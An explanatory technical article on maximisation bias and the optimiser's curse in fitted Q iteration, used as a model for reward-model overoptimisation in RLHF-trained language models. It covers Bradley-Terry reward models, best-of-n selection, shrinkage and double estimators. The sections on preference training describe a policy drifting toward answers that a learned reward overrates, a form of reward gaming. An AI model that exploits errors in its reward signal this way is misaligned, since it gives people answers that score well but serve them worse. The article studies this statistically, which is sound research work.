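# Maximisation bias in fitted Q iteration as a model for reward-model overoptimisation in language models

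## What fitted Q iteration and preference training have in common

Fitted Q iteration (FQI) learns how to act from a fixed log of past decisions. It estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each situation, and the resulting policy takes the action with the highest estimate. Preference training, better known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), tunes language models. People compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns from those comparisons to score answers, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

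Fitted Q iteration (FQI) and preference training were developed for different problems, but in both, the true value of the highest-scoring option tends to be lower than its score. In FQI, this failure can be studied in toy problems where the true values are known. In language models, it is expensive to measure because the true value of an answer is what people would think of it, and that means asking many people. Whether FQI can serve as a model for language models here depends on what causes the failure in each.

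### Acting from a fixed log

In reinforcement learning, a learner observes a state $s$ at each time step, takes an action $a$, and receives a number called the reward, after which a new state follows. In currency trading, for example, the state might be the recent exchange rates and the trader's current position, the actions buy, sell and hold, and the reward the change in the account's value over the next minute, less the cost of trading. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

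The aim is a high total over time, not a high next reward. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* writes this total, the return, as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts at all.

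The action value, or Q-value, $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(S_{t+1}, a') \,\middle|\, S_t = s, A_t = a\right]$$

The value $Q^*$ of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best action in the state it leads to. Someone who knew $Q^*$ exactly could choose the best action in each state by looking up which one has the highest value, without any theory of how exchange rates move.

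In practice we only have estimates of $Q^*$, so the maximum in the equation is taken over estimates, which makes it too high on average (maximisation bias). A good part of the argument depends on where this maximum appears.

Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005) named fitted Q iteration (FQI) in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*. FQI uses a fixed set of records, each holding a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It repeatedly fits a regression to these records to predict the reward plus $\gamma$ times the largest value the previous regression gave for the next state. The final policy takes the action with the highest fitted value.

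Fitted Q iteration learns from a fixed set of data. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Rawat (2026) describes an analyst who receives a log and cannot change the decisions that produced it. Jamieson's lecture slides, *Fitted Q-Iteration*, list the same condition as having no choice in queries. Ernst and colleagues assume nothing in particular about where the records come from, so one long trading session would do, and so would thousands of short ones. But if every trader in the log sold during a sharp fall, the regression will still estimate the value of buying in one by extrapolating from calmer days. The maximum is then taken over all the estimates, with no discount for the extrapolated one.

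### Training on comparisons

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision problem in the terms above. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the next state is the old text with that token added. The model's next state is therefore certain once it
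 picks a token, whereas a trader has to guess what the market does next. But the problem comes with no reward, a number for how good the finished text is, so developers have to build one from human judgements.

The recipe took its present form at OpenAI between 2019 and 2022. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had labellers pick the best of four continuations. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had them choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and the released data set holds 64,832 such comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, moved from summaries to general requests. Its roughly 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

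These labels are noisy. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Stiennon and colleagues changed how they worked with labellers because labellers in the 2019 project had rated summaries highly that its researchers thought were fairly poor. This steady gap between what the labels reward and what people want is label error, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not close it.

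From the comparisons, developers fit a reward model: a network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a labeller prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

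Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of 1 means the higher-scoring answer wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Fitting the reward model, with parameters $\phi$, to a data set $D$ of comparisons then means minimising the Bradley-Terry loss

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred. The loss is small when the model scores preferred answers well above rejected ones. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out a consequence: comparisons pin down only differences in reward. Add 10 to every score and the loss does not move. A trader's action value is an amount of money, and a later account statement can show it to be wrong. A reward score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself.

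The last stage trains the language model, now in the role of policy, to score well. Developers start from a copy that has already learned to imitate good answers, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and maximise

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

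Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's answers have moved from the reference policy's. It is the average of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over answers drawn from the trained policy, and it is zero when the policies are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps answers close to those the reward model saw in its own training. The second reason implies that the reward model's scores are less trustworthy for answers unlike those it was trained on.

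This objective has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues write down:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The ideal trained policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to one. Errors in the score therefore change the probabilities just as real differences in quality do. If two answers are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but the reward model overrates one of them by 0.5, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the overrated answer ends up about 148 times as likely as the other. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, all the probability goes to the answer with the highest score, and the objective becomes a plain maximum. Actual training, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), only approximates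 this solution, but it also shifts probability towards answers with higher scores.

One can also skip the training. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ answers from a model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{i \le n} \, r_\phi(x, y_i), \qquad y_1,\dots,y_n \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)$$

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compares best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, with reinforcement learning. It tests whether the two differ in how they overoptimise, that is, in how answers stop improving as their scores keep rising. For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the reference policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for sixteen samples and only about 5.9 for a thousand. Best-of-n is the easiest case to reason about because it does nothing except select by score.

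The role of preference training has changed since ChatGPT came out. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one part of post-training, alongside imitation of written answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Preference training is still the main method for training style and preferences that no program can check. For these, Lambert says, the reward is at best a proxy for the real objective.

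### Fit, then pick

The two methods can be compared by treating the prompt as the state and the entire answer as one action, as the InstructGPT paper does. Its "bandit environment" shows a prompt, takes an answer, returns a reward and stops. No state follows, so the next-state term of the Bellman equation drops out and the action value is the expected reward. FQI's first pass also estimates the expected immediate reward, by ordinary regression, because it has no next-state values yet. A reward model is therefore close to FQI stopped after one pass, except that it learns from comparisons instead of recorded rewards.

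| | Fitted Q iteration | Preference training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | recorded states, actions, rewards and next states | pairs of answers, with the preferred one marked |
| Fitted estimate | action value of each action in a state | reward of each answer to a prompt |
| Candidates | every action the problem allows | whatever answers the language model can produce |
| Choice | the action with the highest estimate | the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, or a policy shifted towards high scores |
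| Where the maximum enters | in every round of fitting, and again in the final policy | only after the reward model is finished |

Fitted Q iteration and preference training both fit an estimate to limited data, then choose something because its estimate is high. Researchers who study data-driven decisions call the resulting overestimation the winner's curse or the optimiser's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes it for policies in general. Even a model that is highly accurate on its training data has some errors, and optimising against that model systematically selects policies whose value it overestimates.

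Choosing the option that a fitted model rates highest can fail badly even when the data were collected well. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a planner who must choose a treatment level between 0 and 1. Past treatments were uniformly random over the whole range, and the fitted model passes the usual checks for accuracy and calibration. The true outcome is best at some level $t_0$ and is zero at level 1, but the model rates level 1 highest and predicts an outcome of $(1+t_0)/2$ times the true best. If $t_0$ is 0.9, the planner expects 95% of the best possible outcome and gets nothing. The model is accurate on average over the range, but the planner chooses a level where its prediction is badly wrong.

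The last row of the table shows the first important difference between the two methods. FQI uses its maximum in its own training targets, so an overestimate in one round carries over into the next. The Bradley-Terry loss contains no maximum, so a reward model's errors are already there before selection begins to favour the answers it overrates. (Treating each token as an action, as Sun and van der Schaar do, brings back a long chain of steps, though the reward still comes from outside the chain.) An analyst with an old trading log also can't collect new data to correct errors, whereas the InstructGPT procedure allows for new comparisons on answers from the current policy, followed by a new reward model and another round of training, although most of that project's comparisons came from its earlier, supervised models.

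There are three distinct views on how far overestimation in FQI is a model for what happens when a language model trains against a learned reward.

Fitted Q iteration (FQI) and preference training share a selection error. Scores contain noise, so the highest score is high partly by luck, whether it is an action value or a reward. *Statistical Inference of the Value Function for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains FQI's possibly large upward bias in the same way, tracing it to the maximum over estimated values.

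Maximisation bias and reward-model overoptimisation also both come from poor data coverage. The estimates are least accurate for actions or answers unlike those in the data, and optimisation moves towards them. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes inflated action values to this kind of extrapolation, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the corresponding remedy, pessimism about unfamiliar answers, to best-of-n sampling.

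The remaining view is that the comparison is misleading because the data are too different. A trading log records what an action earned, while a preference label records what somebody thought of an answer.

In principle, more data would distinguish noise in the scores from gaps in coverage and label error. Almost any additional labels reduce noise, but only labels on the answers the policy has moved towards reduce a gap in coverage. More comparisons from the same people don't reduce label error.

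## Why the maximum of noisy estimates is too high on average

Noise alone can cause maximisation bias, even if each estimate is right on average and the data cover every action equally well. We can explain why using a single decision, leaving states and future rewards for later.

Suppose there are $n$ actions with true mean rewards $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$, and an estimate $\hat\mu_i$ of each. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that $\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_i] = \mu_i$: if someone collected the data again and again, the errors in each estimate would cancel. Let $m$ be the action with the highest true mean. The largest estimate can't be smaller than the estimate for $m$, because $m$ is one of the candidates:

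$$\max_i \hat\mu_i \;\ge\; \hat\mu_m$$

Now take the average of both sides:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i \hat\mu_i\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_m] = \mu_m = \max_i \mu_i$$

This proof works for error distributions of any shape, and the errors need not be independent. The maximisation bias is the gap between the expected value of the highest estimate and the true value of the best action. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) proves that this bias is zero only if the best action always gets the highest estimate. Whenever another action has a higher estimate, the maximum is above the best action's estimate, $\hat\mu_m$. The maximum is never below $\hat\mu_m$, so nothing cancels the excess.

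### How large the bias is

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the size of the bias for a simple case. They were studying Q-learning, the method of which FQI is a batch version. All $n$ actions are equally good, and each estimate has an independent error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The average overestimate is then

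$$\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

To see where this comes from, rescale the errors so that they run from 0 to 1. The largest of $n$ such errors is below $y$ with probability $y^n$, which gives it a mean of $n/(n+1)$. Undoing the rescaling gives $2\varepsilon \cdot n/(n+1) - \varepsilon$, which is the formula above. With two actions the bias is a third of $\varepsilon$, with five it is two thirds, and with ten it is about 0.82 of it. It can never reach $\varepsilon$, because no single error is larger than that. (In Q-learning the maximum is over the next state's values, so Thrun and Schwartz multiply the whole thing by the discount factor $\gamma$.)

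The average of many rewards has an error closer to a normal distribution, which has no such ceiling. Suppose a trader has to choose which of ten currencies to buy, and all have the same expected gain. The gain on a single trade has a standard deviation of 1%. The log holds 25 trades in each currency, so each average has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$ percentage points. The largest of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average. The currency with the best record will therefore look better than it is by an average of about $1.54 \times 0.2 \approx 0.31$ percentage points. With 100 trades in each currency, four times as many, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points and the bias is half as large.

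There is also a general upper bound, which van Hasselt takes from a 1985 paper by Aven:

$$\text{bias} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_i)}$$

For the ten currencies, the bound is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 10 \times 0.04} = 0.6$. Van Hasselt describes the bound as tight when the estimates are independent and identically distributed, but the actual bias with ten independent normal estimates is only about half as large. The bias reaches the bound only when the errors depend on each other. Suppose that each time, one currency picked at random gets an estimate 0.6 too high and the other nine get estimates 0.067 too low. Every standard error is still 0.2, but the highest estimate is always 0.6 too high.

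### Many similar actions, few samples

The bias grows with the number of candidates, but ever more slowly. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces the figures for equally good options with independent normal errors: 0.56 standard errors for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. The bias is about two standard errors for thirty options. In best-of-n sampling, the bias from independent noise in the scores grows with n in the same way.

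A larger problem in practice is that more candidates usually means less data on each. One of van Hasselt's simulations splits 100,000 website visitors equally among 1,000 advertisements, all with a true click rate of 50%. Each advertisement gets 100 visitors, and the highest observed click rate overstates the true rate by more than 15 percentage points. In a more realistic version, the true rates run from 2% to 5% and there are 300,000 visitors. Taking the highest average was the most accurate of the estimators he tried when there were 30 advertisements, but the least accurate when there were 3,000.

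The bias also depends on how far apart the true values are. If one action is clearly best, its estimate is nearly always the highest, and that estimate is unbiased, so the maximum has little bias. Thrun and Schwartz expect the bias to be near its maximum in fine-grained navigation, where many movements lead to about equally good places, and near zero in games, where few moves are good. Minute-by-minute currency trading is probably closer to navigation, because over one minute the values of buying, selling and holding usually differ by much less than the noise.

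All these figures assume independent errors, but real errors are often linked. If the trader buys all ten currencies with dollars, and the dollar happened to fall during the period in the log, all ten averages are too high together. This shared error doesn't affect which currency has the highest average. Smith and Winkler, in an example Ben-Haim reproduces, consider two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be high or low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is high 75% of the time, and the winner is overrated on average by half that fixed amount. If the errors always move together, the average bias is zero. The bias is largest if they always move in opposite directions, because one estimate is then always high. A regression fitted to a trading log also has linked errors, because nearby states and actions share data. Thrun and Schwartz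 say that such dependence will probably change the amount of overestimation but is hard to quantify.

### An inflated value and a wrong choice

So far we have compared the highest estimate with the true value of the best action. Someone who acts on the estimates cares instead about the gap between the chosen action's estimated value and that same action's true value. Smith and Winkler (2006) used this gap to define the optimiser's curse in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They consider a decision analyst who estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased, a client who always follows the advice should expect the recommended options to be worth less, on average, than estimated.

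The chosen option is at best as good as the best one, so the expected disappointment is at least as large as the maximisation bias. The difference between them is the loss from choosing wrongly, which decision theorists call regret. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, write this as an identity. With $k$ for the option that has the highest estimate,

$$\underbrace{\hat\mu_k - \mu_k}_{\text{disappointment}} \;=\; \underbrace{\hat\mu_k - \max_i \mu_i}_{\text{inflation of the maximum}} \;+\; \underbrace{\max_i \mu_i - \mu_k}_{\text{regret}}$$

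Smith and Winkler's example has three options with true values $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, each estimated with a standard error of 1. The averages are as follows.

| Gap Δ | Chance of choosing the best | Maximisation bias | Regret | Disappointment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

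The 2006 paper mistakenly reported disappointments that shrank much faster as the gap grew. Their 2007 *Correction to* that paper traced the mistake to the simulation and gave the figures in the last column. The third column uses the original figures because they match the maximisation bias, which is the difference between the winning estimate and the best option's true value.

At a gap of 2, the maximisation bias has almost gone, but the client is still disappointed by 0.21 on average. About three quarters of that disappointment comes from the 8% of cases where the wrong option won.

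Overestimating every option by the same amount doesn't change which one is chosen. If the estimate for every currency rises by 0.31, the trader still picks the same currency, and only the profit forecast is wrong. For the same reason, a large overestimate in a table of action values need not mean a bad policy, at least before FQI uses the inflated maximum in its next round of fitting.

When noise differs between actions, picking the highest estimate favours the actions that are least well measured. Suppose one currency earns 0.1 points more than each of the other nine. If all ten averages have a standard error of 0.2, the better currency has the highest estimate about one time in five. If it instead has thousands of trades, so that its average is almost exactly right, and the other nine are unchanged, it has the highest estimate only about 4% of the time. Better data on the best currency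 makes the trader less likely to choose it, because its accurate average must now exceed the highest of nine noisy ones.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about a value. Before looking at the estimates, the analyst writes down a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true values. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with each estimate. If the true values vary normally around a mean $m$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and estimate $i$ has a normal error with standard error $s_i$, the corrected value is

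$$\tilde\mu_i = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_i^2}\,\big(\hat\mu_i - m\big)$$

The correction moves each estimate towards $m$, and it moves noisier estimates by a larger fraction of their distance from $m$. If $\tau$ and $s_i$ are equal, it halves the distance.

The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short argument for why this correction removes the disappointment. The corrected value $\tilde\mu_i$ is the average true value of option $i$ given the estimates. Which option wins depends only on the estimates, so the winner's corrected value also equals its average true value, and the expected disappointment is zero. By the same reasoning, choosing the highest corrected value does at least as well on average as choosing the highest raw estimate.

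If every option has the same prior and the same standard error, shrinkage changes the forecast but not the choice, because it pulls all the estimates by the same proportion and so preserves their order. With unequal noise, it can change the choice. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post about Smith and Winkler's paper, gives a hypothetical example with ten boxes of gold coins. One has an exact label of 50. The other nine have labels with a large random error, the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest of them is 60. All nine actually hold 45 coins. The highest of their labels would then be about 57 on average, so 60 is roughly what one should expect.

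Whether shrinkage would have led to the right box depends on the prior. The error on a noisy label has a standard deviation of about 8. Someone who knows that boxes hold 45 coins, give or take 5, would shrink the noisy label of 60 to about 49 and take the box marked 50. Someone who thinks the contents vary by 10 would shrink it only to 54 and choose the wrong box.

The method's weak point is its reliance on the prior. The guarantee of no disappointment holds on average over true values drawn from the prior, so it fails if the prior is wrong. A very flat prior hardly shrinks the estimates, which leaves the winner's estimate too high on average. One remedy is to estimate the prior from the options themselves. In the currency example, the ten averages would differ by about as much as their standard errors predict, which suggests that the true values hardly differ. A model fitted this way would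 therefore pull the winner's estimate most of the way back to the group average. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a version for sets of experiments, in which the amount of shrinkage can vary between experiments.

A prior that looks neutral can also bias the estimate. Van Hasselt considers two fair coins, each tossed twice, and estimates the larger chance of heads using a uniform prior on each coin's chance. The estimate averages 0.658, although the true value is 0.5. It is too high because two separate uniform priors together imply that the larger chance is probably high. Before any tosses, its expected value is already two thirds. Van Hasselt concludes that using the prior is worse than taking the higher of the two observed frequencies, for which he gives an average of 21/32, or 0.656. That figure looks like a slip, since listing the possible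 tosses gives 11/16, or 0.688. The Bayesian estimate is therefore slightly better here.

### Splitting the data

Another approach needs no prior. The bias arises because the same lucky error both wins the contest and sets the reported value. Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) separates the two jobs. Call the ordinary maximum of the estimates the single estimator. The double estimator splits the data at random into halves A and B, finds the action $a^*$ with the highest average in A, and takes that action's average in B as its value. The errors in B had no part in the choice, so

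$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\mu^B_{a^*}\big] = \sum_i P(a^* = i)\,\mu_i \;\le\; \max_i \mu_i$$

The sum is a weighted average of true values, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The double estimator is therefore too low on average if there is any chance that half A picks an inferior action. It is unbiased when all the actions are equally good, which is when the single estimator does worst. For the ten currencies, it would remove the whole bias of 0.31.

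The average in B is an unbiased estimate of how good $a^*$ is, so a trader who buys $a^*$ won't be disappointed on average. But the Bellman equation uses the value of the best action, and the average in B underestimates that value by the expected regret. Splitting also leaves only half the data for choosing the action, which makes the choice worse. Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with several treatments and found that a form of splitting gave the least biased forecasts when the treatments were similar, while the uncorrected averages did best when the treatments differed a lot. For picking a treatment, the uncorrected averages were best whenever the treatments really differed.

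D’Eramo, Cini and colleagues (2021), in *Gaussian Approximation for Bias Reduction in Q-Learning*, put a third estimator between these two. Their weighted estimator averages all the estimates, weighting each by the probability that it is the largest:

$$\hat\mu^{\text{weighted}} = \sum_i w_i\,\hat\mu_i, \qquad w_i \approx P\Big(\hat\mu_i = \max_j \hat\mu_j\Big)$$

D'Eramo and colleagues compute the weights by treating each estimate as the mean of a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the estimate's standard error. Two actions with nearly equal estimates get nearly equal weights, and an action whose estimate is far above the rest gets almost all the weight. The weighted estimate can't exceed the single estimator, which puts a weight of one on the largest estimate. They also prove that the weighted estimator's bias is never below that of the double estimator. The weighted estimator's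 bias can be positive or negative.

They compare the three on two actions with a standard deviation of 10 and 100 samples each, which makes the standard error 1. The biases for this case, which follow from the normal distribution, are:

| Gap between true means | Single | Weighted | Double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +0.56 | +0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.35 | +0.19 | −0.20 |
| 1 | +0.20 | +0.04 | −0.31 |
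| 2 | +0.05 | −0.08 | −0.32 |
| 3 | +0.01 | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The double estimator has the smallest bias for gaps up to about 0.5, the weighted estimator between about 0.5 and 1.8, and the single estimator beyond that. So the cure can be worse than the disease: at a gap of 2, the double estimator's error is six times the one it was meant to remove. Van Hasselt conjectured a floor for it,

$$\text{bias} \;\ge\; -\frac12\left(\sqrt{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu^A_i)} + \sqrt{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu^B_i)}\right)$$

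and proved it for two actions. It is very loose. In this example it allows a bias of −2, and the worst that actually occurs is about −0.34.

In general, no formula for estimating the largest mean is right on average for all values of the true means. Van Hasselt cites a 1968 proof by Blumenthal and Cohen for two normal distributions, which Dhariyal, Sharma and Krishnamoorthy extended in 1985 to more variables and other distributions. If one of two true means rises past the other, a graph of the larger mean is flat until they cross, then turns a corner and rises. An estimator's average over normal noise changes smoothly as the true means change, because averaging over the noise smooths out any corner in the formula. A smooth curve can't match a line with a corner everywhere, so every estimator is biased for some values of the means. This is consistent with Smith and Winkler's correction, which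 is right on average over a prior but can be wrong for any particular set of true values.

Later work has mostly accepted this and looked for ways to adjust the bias. Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing*, average the estimates of all actions that a statistical test can't distinguish from the one with the highest estimate. At a significance level of 0.5 this is the single estimator, and a stricter level includes more actions and lowers the result. But the best level depends on the gaps between the true values, which the trader is trying to learn. The gaps also differ from state to state. In a quiet market all the actions may be worth about the same, while during a crash one may be far better than the rest, so a correction that suits the first state can be badly wrong in the second.

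## How fitted Q iteration turns that error into wrong policies

Fitted Q iteration uses the largest estimated action value in a state to compute the training targets for the states that lead there. An overestimate in one state therefore affects the values learned for other states, and the final policy can favour actions that lead to the states whose values are most overestimated.

### The algorithm

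Ernst and colleagues start with a batch of records $(s_i, a_i, r_i, s'_i)$, any regression method, and an estimate $\hat Q_0$ that is zero everywhere. Round $k$ has two steps.

1. For every record, compute the target $y_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q_{k-1}(s'_i, a')$.
2. Fit a regression that predicts $y_i$ from $(s_i, a_i)$, and call the result $\hat Q_k$.

$\hat Q_k$ estimates value over $k$ steps. Each iteration uses the same records and changes only the targets.

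Suppose one record shows a trader who bought in a calm market and gained 0.02. The previous regression values the actions in the next state at 0.30 for buying, 0.25 for holding and 0.10 for selling. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the new target is $0.02 + 0.99 \times 0.30 = 0.317$. If the true value of buying is 0.25, this target is about 0.05 too high, and the next regression fits it as though it had been observed.

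The targets are also noisy because the same action can lead to different next states. Regression averages out most of this noise over many records, but it can't remove the maximisation bias, which raises the targets on average.

The number of rounds needed depends on the discount factor. A policy based on the exact $k$-step values loses at most $2\gamma^k B/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the long run, where $B$ is the largest possible reward. With $B = 1$, this bound falls below 0.1 after 73 rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$ and after 1,215 at $\gamma = 0.99$. But fitted values aren't exact, and every extra round takes another maximum over them. Ernst and colleagues also consider stopping when two successive estimates are close together, but with some regression methods the estimates never converge.

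### How the inflation accumulates

Assume that every maximum is too high by the same amount $c$ on average, in every state and every round. Let $b_k$ be the average inflation of $\hat Q_k$. The first targets contain only rewards, so $b_1 = 0$. After that, each round inherits the previous inflation, adds $c$ and discounts the sum:

$$b_{k+1} = \gamma\,(b_k + c), \qquad\text{so}\qquad b_k = c\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}) \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma}$$

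Thrun and Schwartz use the same recursion in their proofs. With $c = 0.1$, the inflation tends to 0.9 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and to 9.9 when $\gamma = 0.99$. In the second case it builds up slowly, reaching about 0.95 after ten maxima and 6.3 after a hundred.

The formula treats $c$ as constant, although it differs from state to state. It also assumes that the regression adds no bias of its own and that the task never ends. If there is a final state, its value needs no maximum, and the inflation is smaller near the end than far from it.

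With a fixed batch, the errors are also the same in every round. Take the ten equally good currencies again, and suppose the trader picks one of them over and over, always returning to the same state. If $\hat r_a$ is the average recorded gain of currency $a$, FQI converges to

$$\hat Q(a) = \hat r_a + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{a'} \hat r_{a'}$$

FQI picks the currency with the luckiest record in every round. In this example $c$ was 0.31 percentage points, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the values are about 30 points too high on average. Running more rounds on the same batch doesn't correct this. New data in each round would give the same average inflation, but lucky and unlucky rounds would partly cancel. With a single batch, FQI multiplies the same chance error by 99, so the inflation varies about 14 times as much from one batch to another.

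This inflation is equal for all ten currencies, so it leaves their order unchanged. The policy gets worse when actions lead to states with different amounts of inflation. Suppose action A leads to a state where the best option is worth 1.0 and its estimate is accurate. Action B leads to a state with ten options worth 0.9 each, estimated with a standard error of 0.2. The highest of those ten estimates averages about 1.21, so FQI will usually choose B. Unlimited records of the choice between A and B wouldn't help, because the regression would fit the inflated targets more precisely.

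### How accurate the estimates have to be

Thrun and Schwartz worked out when this inflation should stop Q-learning from finding the best policy. In their tasks, actions are deterministic and the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. The correct action values fall by a factor of $\gamma$ with each step away from the goal, so they rise along the best path. If the estimates don't rise too, the learner may prefer to stay where it is or go back.

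Let $n$ be the number of actions and $\varepsilon$ the largest error of a single estimate. If every value on the path has the full inflation $c = \varepsilon(n-1)/(n+1)$, Thrun and Schwartz expect failure when the discount factor $\gamma$ exceeds $1/(1+c)$. With five actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this threshold is about 0.94.

The requirement is stricter if the learner already has the correct values everywhere except at the start of a path of $L$ steps. The first value must be $\gamma^L$, the second is $\gamma^{L-1}$, and inflation in the first must not close the gap between them:

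$$\gamma^{L-1} - \gamma^{L} \;\ge\; \gamma c$$

A discount factor near 1 makes neighbouring values almost equal. A low one shrinks both values towards zero, which also leaves only a small gap. The best compromise is $\gamma = (L-2)/(L-1)$, and even then the learner should fail if

$$\varepsilon > \frac{n+1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{(L-2)^{L-2}}{(L-1)^{L-1}}$$

For a 60-step task with five actions, $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.00943, which is less than 1% of the reward at the goal. For ten steps the limit is about 0.065, and for 1,000 steps it is 0.00055.

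These are worst cases with independent, uniformly distributed errors, and "failure" means missing the best policy, so the learned policy may still be decent. Thrun and Schwartz also simulated a robot that had to reach a goal around an obstacle, with five actions. The method that worked best, a local regression on stored examples, failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. One type of neural network with linear outputs often learned values that exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the largest final reward was 1. The accumulation formula gives an excess of 10 at $\gamma = 0.98$ when $c$ is only about 0.2. The same network did much better with sigmoidal outputs, which have a fixed ceiling. These simulations used Q-learning with stored experience, which computes its targets as FQI does but updates the estimates differently.

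### What a guarantee requires

FQI does find good policies under certain conditions. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove a compact version of the standard guarantee. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of functions the regression can produce, which they take to be finite, and let $V_{\max}$ be the largest possible return. After enough rounds, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's return is within $\eta V_{\max}$ of the best possible if the number of records is of the order of

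$$n \;\sim\; \frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\eta^2\,(1-\gamma)^4}$$

Halving the permitted loss $\eta$ requires four times as many records, and raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 requires ten thousand times as many. The guarantee is consistent with the accumulation formula, because more data makes each estimate more accurate, which reduces $c$ and therefore the total inflation. It also applies when FQI reuses the same batch in every round, whereas the 2008 guarantee by Munos and Szepesvári, as Rawat describes it, assumes new samples each time.

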